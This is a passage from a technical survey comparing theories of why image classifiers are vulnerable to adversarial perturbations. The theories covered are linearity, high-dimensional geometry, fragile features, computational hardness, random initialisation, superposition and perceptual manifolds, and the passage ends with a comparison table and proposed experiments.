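Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial vulnerability to linearity. Suppose a linear score has n inputs and its weights have an average absolute value of m. An attacker who adds ε to every input with a positive weight and subtracts ε from every input with a negative weight raises the score by εmn, which is ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Because ε limits the change to each input separately, it stays the same as n grows, while the effect on the score grows with n. With m = 0.01 and ε = 8/255, the score changes by 0.25 for an MNIST image of 784 numbers, by 0.96 for a CIFAR-10 image and by 47 for an ImageNet image of 150,528 numbers.

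Engineers favour units that behave almost linearly, such as ReLUs, because they are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that this makes networks linear enough for the same attack to work. Their main evidence is that one step along the signs of the loss gradient fools very different models. A step with ε = 0.25 raised the error of a linear classifier for the digits 3 and 7 from 1.6 to 99 per cent. An ensemble that averaged the predictions of twelve deep networks still misclassified 91.1 per cent of the examples designed against it.

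Linearity would also explain why one perturbation fools several models, because models trained on the same task learn similar weights. Goodfellow and colleagues found that when a deep network and a linear classifier both misclassified an adversarial digit, they assigned it the same wrong class 84.6 per cent of the time. In the same comparison, the deep network agreed just 54.3 per cent of the time with a radial basis function network, whose units respond only to inputs close to a stored template. The radial basis function network, which is strongly nonlinear, still misclassified 55.4 per cent of adversarial digits, but its average confidence was 1.2 per cent in those mistakes and 60.6 per cent on unaltered digits.

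The number of inputs, n, can't be the whole explanation, because the useful part of the score may also grow with n. For example, repeating every pixel of an image, with the same weight on each copy, multiplies the score and the attacker's effect on it by the same factor. Linearity therefore makes a model vulnerable only if the weights are spread over many pixels that each carry little information about the class. Salvatore and colleagues add that attacks with many steps work better than attacks with one, which suggests that the curvature of the score also matters.

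Support vector machines with nonlinear features resist small perturbations much better than neural networks do. Researchers took this as a sign that networks are not nonlinear enough, which made the linear explanation attractive. Nar and Sastry object that the two also differ in their loss functions, since support vector machines use the hinge loss and networks almost always use cross-entropy. They give examples of linear classifiers of two-dimensional points that cross-entropy training leaves with very small margins. The linear explanation doesn't account for these margins, because it relies on small changes adding up over thousands of inputs, and these classifiers have only two.

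This shows that the loss can produce a small margin by itself, but it does not show that linearity is harmless in images. Training with squared error also did not protect the unseen images of horses and planes in Nar and Sastry's test.

The linear account predicts that random copies will fail, as they did in the experiments with noisy digits. It also predicts that penalising the sum of the absolute weights should help. Goodfellow and colleagues tried this penalty on the first layer of a deep MNIST network. Even a coefficient of 0.0025 was so strong that the network got more than 5 per cent of its training digits wrong, while weaker penalties brought no regularisation benefit. They argue that the penalty overestimates the damage an attack can do to a deep network. They give no error rate under attack for these networks, so the test is better evidence about ordinary accuracy than about robustness.

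### Errors close to most points

In high dimensions, a few errors can lie close to almost every input. Gilmer and colleagues showed this with two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. They trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million points to classify points by sphere, and it made no mistakes on 20 million test points. PGD restricted to the inner sphere still found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points. By comparison, the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart.

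Their theorem holds for any classifier of these data. Suppose it misclassifies a share μ of the inner sphere. The errors lie farthest from the other points, on average, when they form a single cap around a pole. In n dimensions, each coordinate of a random point has a standard deviation of about 1/√n, so almost all points lie near the equator. A cap that contains a share μ of them must reach down to a height of about

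Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n,

and this is roughly the greatest possible average distance to an error. With 500 dimensions and an error rate of 1 per cent, it is 0.10. To double it, the classifier would have to reduce its error rate to about one in 600,000.

More data removed the adversarial examples in one of these experiments. Gilmer and colleagues trained a network whose hidden units square their inputs, so its decision boundary is an ellipsoid. The network classifies every point correctly if its 500 coefficients, one for each axis, all lie between 0.59 and 1. Training on an unlimited supply of fresh points brought every coefficient into this range. Training on one million points left most of them outside it, although the network again made no errors on 20 million test points. The effects of the wrong coefficients cancel out for a typical point, but an attacker can move the point towards an axis where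 they don't.

Training with cross-entropy also made a model vulnerable when it started with every coefficient correct. The average loss kept falling, but after 1,000 steps PGD could find errors again. This fits Nar and Sastry's view that the loss function matters, even though the data here vary in every direction.

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) applies similar geometry to noisy images. If a network misclassifies a share μ of the copies of an image with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, at least half of all copies lie within σΦ⁻¹(1 − μ) of an error. With σ = 0.1 and μ = 1 per cent, that distance is 0.23, whereas the noise has a typical length of 5.5 for a CIFAR-10 image. A network therefore can't be robust at noisy images unless it classifies almost all of them correctly. Noise augmentation can help meet this condition, but meeting it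 doesn't guarantee robustness.

Some theorems go further and ask whether any classifier could be robust. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, consider images whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1, and a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of all possible images. Let U be the highest density of that class, relative to images spread evenly over all possibilities. A random image of the class is then either misclassified or has an adversarial example within a Euclidean distance ε, with a probability of at least

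1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε).

The number of pixels does not appear in this formula, but U can become very large as the number of pixels grows. Suppose a class evenly fills a box that covers half the range of each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image. U is then 2³⁰⁷², and the theorem guarantees adversarial examples only at distances of about 18 or more. Two random points in the full range are about 23 apart, so a distance of 18 is not a small change. For the usual maximum-norm limit of 8/255, this form of the bound is negative for every class, so it guarantees nothing.

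Shafahi and colleagues themselves doubt that dimension is the main cause. They prove that enlarging MNIST digits by repeating pixels does not change the fundamental limit on robustness, after adjusting for the images' greater length as vectors. Ordinary networks did become more fragile on the enlarged digits, but adversarially trained networks followed the predicted scaling, and Shafahi and colleagues attribute the ordinary networks' fragility to weak training. CIFAR-10 networks were far easier to fool than networks for digits enlarged to 56 × 56 pixels, though the inputs have almost the same dimension. They conclude that the complexity of the images matters more than their dimension.

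Later measurements support both parts of this explanation. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) finds that real image classes are too concentrated to satisfy the assumptions of such theorems, but that attacks still become easier as resolution rises. On one collection, the mean squared change per pixel in an attack fell from 0.000667 at a resolution of 64 to 0.0000432 at 400, so the typical change in a pixel fell about fourfold. The total Euclidean length of the perturbation rose by about 60 per cent, whereas enlarging the images by repeating pixels should have raised it more than sixfold.

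The distances between real images are the best evidence against any claim that adversarial examples are inevitable. Yang and colleagues found that the closest CIFAR-10 training images of different classes were far enough apart for a function to be robust at all of them, even with more than three times the usual perturbation budget. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) discusses limits that apply even to a classifier that makes no errors on unperturbed images. For a given training set, such a limit exists only if an attacker can move two images of different classes to the same point, and the CIFAR-10 training set has no such pair at 8/255.

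Separation doesn't refute Gilmer and colleagues' argument, though, because their spheres are also separated, by 0.3, and they claim only that a classifier with some errors has errors near most points. Their argument is weaker when extended from spheres to photographs. They constructed a region that contains 1 per cent of MNIST digits and lies at an average distance of 6.59 from a digit. An ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7 per cent had errors at an average distance of 1.3. A network with this level of test error could therefore be much more robust than the one training found, so something other than test error must explain the difference.

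Under this explanation, new images help by reducing the test error, and a weight penalty helps only if it reduces the error or moves the remaining errors away from the data.

### Useful but fragile features

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that a network may be fragile because it learns patterns in images that predict the class well but that a tiny perturbation can reverse. Ordinary training rewards accuracy, so the network learns to use these patterns along with the sturdier ones that people notice.

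In an artificial example, the label y is +1 or −1. One strong input equals y for 95 per cent of the points and −y for the rest. Each of 1,000 weak inputs averages 0.1y and varies independently with a standard deviation of 1. The sum of the weak inputs has the correct sign for 99.9 per cent of the points, so a classifier gains accuracy by using them. But an attacker who may change each input by 0.2 can shift the weak inputs' average from 0.1y to −0.1y, and their sum then has the wrong sign for 99.9 per cent of the points. A classifier that used only the strong input would remain 95 per cent accurate under the same attack.

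In their central experiment, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on images whose labels looked wrong to a person. They perturbed each training image slightly until a standard network assigned it to a chosen class, then used that class as the label, so a picture of a dog might be labeled "cat". A new network trained only on these images could still classify unaltered images.

The artificial example reproduces this result. If we give each point a new random label t and shift its weak inputs by 0.2 towards t, the strong input contains no information about t, while the weak inputs average 0.1t or 0.3t. A classifier trained on these points learns to add up the weak inputs. On unaltered points the weak inputs still average 0.1y, so the classifier is correct 99.9 per cent of the time, although about half of its training labels looked wrong.

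This experiment is hard to explain if adversarial examples come only from weights that the data leave undetermined. In the earlier network with the idle weight of −20, the attack activated a unit that no training point activates. A second network trained on perturbed and relabelled copies could learn about that unusual region, but not which pattern separates the original classes. The new networks' success therefore shows that at least some perturbations contain patterns that predict the class. It does not show that all of them do, because a network can learn even if only some of the perturbations in its training set are informative.

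Salvatore and colleagues object that the theory does not explain a broader change in robust networks. They argue that, besides ignoring certain features, a robust network assigns to each class a set of inputs with far fewer effective dimensions than a non-robust network does. The two observations may still be compatible, since a network that stops responding to thousands of weak patterns could change in this way.

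If the theory is right, adding more unaltered images will not remove the weakness, because the fragile patterns are useful in those images too. The effect of a penalty depends on how it measures the weights. In the example, a score of 1 at a typical point requires a weight of 1 on the strong input or a weight of 0.01 on each weak input. Weight decay penalises the sum of squared weights, which is 1 for the strong input and 0.1 for the weak inputs, so it favours the fragile solution. A penalty on absolute weights favours the robust solution, because the sums are then 1 and 10, but ordinary accuracy drops from 99.9 to 95 per cent.

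### Robust classifiers that are hard to find

Even if a robust classifier exists and the data contain enough information to identify it, there may be no practical algorithm for finding it. Bubeck and colleagues (2019) proved in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* that learning a robust classifier can be computationally hard.

A problem from cryptography illustrates the idea. Suppose each input contains 1,000 numbers that are +1 or −1 at random. The label is the product of 500 of them, but the learner isn't told which 500, and 10 per cent of the labels are wrong. Each input also contains one small number, equal to 0.01 times the label it received. Multiplying the correct 500 numbers predicts the label with 90 per cent accuracy, and small perturbations cannot change the sign of any of them. A few thousand examples would in principle be enough to identify the right 500. But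 there are more than 10²⁹⁹ possible sets, and cryptographers assume that no efficient method solves this kind of problem. Training would instead produce a model that uses the small number, which predicts the labels perfectly, but an attacker could reverse any prediction by changing that number by 0.02.

Here the training algorithm cannot use the information in extra data. Limiting the slope of the score would stop the network from relying on the small number, but the network would learn nothing to replace it, so accuracy would fall to about 50 per cent.

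A proof that some tasks are hard does not show that image classification is one of them, and the partial success of adversarial training suggests that robust image classification is at least not hopeless. Networks can also be fragile on tasks that are not hard. In the clustered data that Frei and colleagues analysed, a nearest-neighbour classifier was robust and easy to compute, yet the trained ReLU networks were fragile.

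### Fragility before training

Networks are already fragile when their weights are random. *Adversarial examples in random neural networks with general activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2023) studies a two-layer network with m hidden units and a d-dimensional input of length √d. The first-layer weights have variance 1/d and the output weights have variance 1/m, which keeps the typical score near 1 for any d and m.

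The gradient of the score also has a length of about 1, so a step of length 1 or 2 against it is usually enough to reverse the score's sign. The input has length √d, which is about 55 for d = 3,072, so the attacker needs to change the input by only a few per cent. Montanari and Wu prove that, as the input dimension and the number of units grow, the probability that a single gradient step reverses the sign approaches one, and the step's length becomes a vanishing fraction of the input's.

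Earlier proofs limited the width of the network, which left open whether extremely wide networks might be safer. Montanari and Wu removed that limit and allowed almost any activation function. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) covers random convolutional networks. However, the scale of the input can matter. If every hidden unit computes max(0, t − 1) and the input has a very small norm, all the units are inactive and a small perturbation has no effect.

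Geometry can show that a misclassified point lies near most inputs, but it does not explain why one gradient step finds it so easily. Montanari and Wu's proof explains this for random networks by showing that the score is close to linear along the gradient, though not necessarily in every direction.

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so its vulnerability to adversarial examples can't come from the training data. This is consistent with Nar and Sastry, because part of that vulnerability can remain after training, in the weights that the data don't determine. If it does, smaller initial weights and weight decay should help, as they did for Melamed and colleagues, but more images of the same kind should not.

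Random starting weights cannot fully explain why trained networks are vulnerable. If they did, two networks with different starting weights would have different weak directions, and an attack on one would rarely work on the other. But attacks often transfer between trained networks, which suggests that training creates shared weaknesses.

### Features that share directions

In *superposition*, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes adversarial examples to this overlap. Its title is a response to the title of the paper by Ilyas and colleagues.

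Suppose a layer with 100 dimensions represents 1,000 features, each by a random direction. Two such directions typically overlap by about 0.1, so a feature of strength 1 disturbs the reading of another by about 0.1. If an ordinary image activates only five other features, their disturbances partly cancel, leaving a total of about 0.2. An attacker who can change every other feature by ε, choosing each sign so that the disturbances add, can shift the reading by about 80ε. Changing each feature by 0.0125 would therefore make an absent feature appear fully present.

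Random changes of the same size would shift the reading by only about 3ε, so ordinary augmentation would rarely expose the problem. A penalty on the weights could force the directions to be perpendicular, but the layer could then represent only 100 of the 1,000 features, which might reduce accuracy.

This mechanism fits well with low-dimensional hidden signals. If the same 1,000 features had to share 25 dimensions instead of 100, the typical overlap would double and the attacker could shift the reading by about 160ε. Nar and Sastry's explanation concerns weights that receive too little information. Crowding features into few dimensions would cause harm even if the data determined every weight exactly.

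The example assumes that small changes to the pixels can move all the features independently, which may not be true of a real network. Testing the theory on a large image classifier also requires a way to identify its features, because otherwise a researcher can't tell how many features share a layer or how much they overlap.

### The sets of inputs that networks accept

Salvatore and colleagues ask which inputs a network would confidently call a cat, rather than how far an image is from the boundary. They call this set the network's perceptual manifold, and define it as all inputs for which the network gives the class a probability above 0.9.

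To sample the set, they start from an image of random noise and follow the gradient until the network is confident enough. They then measure how many directions the samples vary in. If the variances along the main directions are λ₁, λ₂ and so on, the effective dimension is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

Three equal variances give 3, while variances of 4, 1 and 1 give 2.

For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the effective dimension was about 3,060 out of 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. For a standard ImageNet network, it was more than 130,000, compared with about 20 for the photographs. The samples looked like noise. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, produced sets just as large for a meaningless string of letters as for "a photo of a bedroom".

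If the set for "cat" reaches into almost every part of the input space, any picture of a dog lies close to it. Salvatore and colleagues therefore predicted that more robust networks would have sets of lower dimension, and confirmed this across 18 CIFAR-10 networks. In a network with a robust accuracy of 43 per cent, the effective dimension still ranged from about 1,400 to 3,000, depending on the class. In the most robust networks, it averaged about 250. In one of these, with a robust accuracy of 71 per cent, the dimensions for deer, dog and horse were 80, 133 and 140, and a person could recognise some of the samples for these classes.

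The correlation is informative, but it is doubtful that dimension causes the vulnerability. The output of these networks changes continuously with the input, so if a network classifies an image confidently, it also confidently classifies every input in a small ball around that image. Strictly speaking, any non-empty set of confidently classified inputs therefore has all 3,072 dimensions. The measured dimension describes how the samples spread out, which depends partly on the sampling method. Sampling starts from noise images that vary in every direction. If a network needs only a tiny change to classify them confidently, the samples remain almost as varied as the original noise. A short distance to the set thus automatically produces a high effective dimension, so the high dimension may be a result of the vulnerability rather than its cause.

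A linear classifier is another example. Each of its classes occupies one side of a flat boundary and extends in all directions, whether the margin is the best possible or a fifth of that. Salvatore and colleagues also derive the distance from a random point to an ellipsoid, as a simplified version of their argument. The average squared distance is about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid and about 50 for one with all 3,072 dimensions. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, which is still four times the longest perturbation that the usual CIFAR-10 budget allows.

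An older experiment suggests what augmentation could do about these sets. Goodfellow and colleagues gave random noise to an MNIST network, which assigned 98 per cent of the noise images to some digit with a probability above one half. Using noise as examples of non-digits, they could train a network to reject all such images without harming its accuracy on real digits. But an attacker could still fool it by taking a single gradient step from a noise image.

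Training on realistic new images may do more to remove adversarial examples. Salvatore and colleagues take the success of generated training images as a sign that these images bring a network's sets closer to the real distribution of images. Their theory makes no clear prediction about penalties on the weights.

Low-dimensional hidden signals and large sets of accepted inputs can both describe the same network. In the deep linear networks of Theorems 4 and 5, the score depends on only one direction of the image, so each class extends along the other 3,071.

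### How the explanations compare

The table sets the excitation account beside its rivals. The predictions about penalties concern those computed from the weights alone.

| Proposed cause | Altered copies and new images | Penalties on the weights | Relation to the excitation account |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poor excitation of the weights | Little help while hidden signals stay low-dimensional | An effective one may not exist for neural networks | – |
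| Linearity | Random copies fail | A penalty on absolute weights should help | Compatible, but works even when the data determine every weight |
| Ordinary errors in high dimensions | New images help by reducing errors | Help if they reduce errors or move them away from the data | Compatible, since poor excitation could cause some errors |
| Predictive but fragile features | More unaltered images do not help | Depends on the norm, and costs accuracy | Conflicts wherever the data determine the fragile weights |
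| Computational hardness | The algorithm cannot use the extra information | Block the fragile solution without supplying another | Compatible, but locates the difficulty in the search |
| Random starting weights | No help in directions where the data do not vary | Weight decay helps | Closely related, since unexcited weights keep their starting values |
| Superposition | Random copies mostly miss the overlap | Can reduce overlap, at the cost of features | Compatible, since fewer dimensions mean more overlap |
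| Large sets of accepted inputs | Realistic images may help, random noise does little | No clear prediction | Compatible, since both can describe the same network |

Most of these causes could operate together. In the example with 1,000 weak inputs, the attack works because the inputs are predictive and a linear score adds them up. Montanari and Wu also observe that fragile features do not by themselves conflict with approximate linearity. Poor excitation and fragile features disagree most, because the first assumes that the data contain too little information about a direction, while the second assumes that they give the network clear reason to use it.

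An experiment on the hidden layers could distinguish between these two explanations. In an ordinarily trained network, a researcher would find the directions in which the training images' signals vary at some layer, then remove every other component of the signal before passing it on. This would hardly change the predictions for training images. If the weakness comes from weights that those images never excited at that layer, the modified network should be much harder to attack. If it comes from predictive features, attacks should still succeed, because those features are among the directions that remain. The attacker would have to search for new perturbations against the modified network, since old ones might fail only because they were designed for the original.

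The mislabelled-image experiment could then measure how much each cause contributes. A researcher would make one training set from perturbations that act through the excited directions and another from perturbations that act through the other directions. If the first set contains predictive features, new networks trained on it should learn to classify ordinary images. If networks trained on the second set learn nothing about ordinary images, yet its perturbations fool the original network as often as those in the first set, both causes contribute.

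A researcher could test the theory about large sets on certified networks. The networks with orthogonal layers have a guaranteed margin that does not depend on any attack, so the researcher could measure the effective dimension of the sets of inputs they accept, after adjusting the confidence threshold to the scale of their scores. If a network with a large certified margin had sets of high dimension, this would show that robustness to perturbations within that margin does not require small sets.
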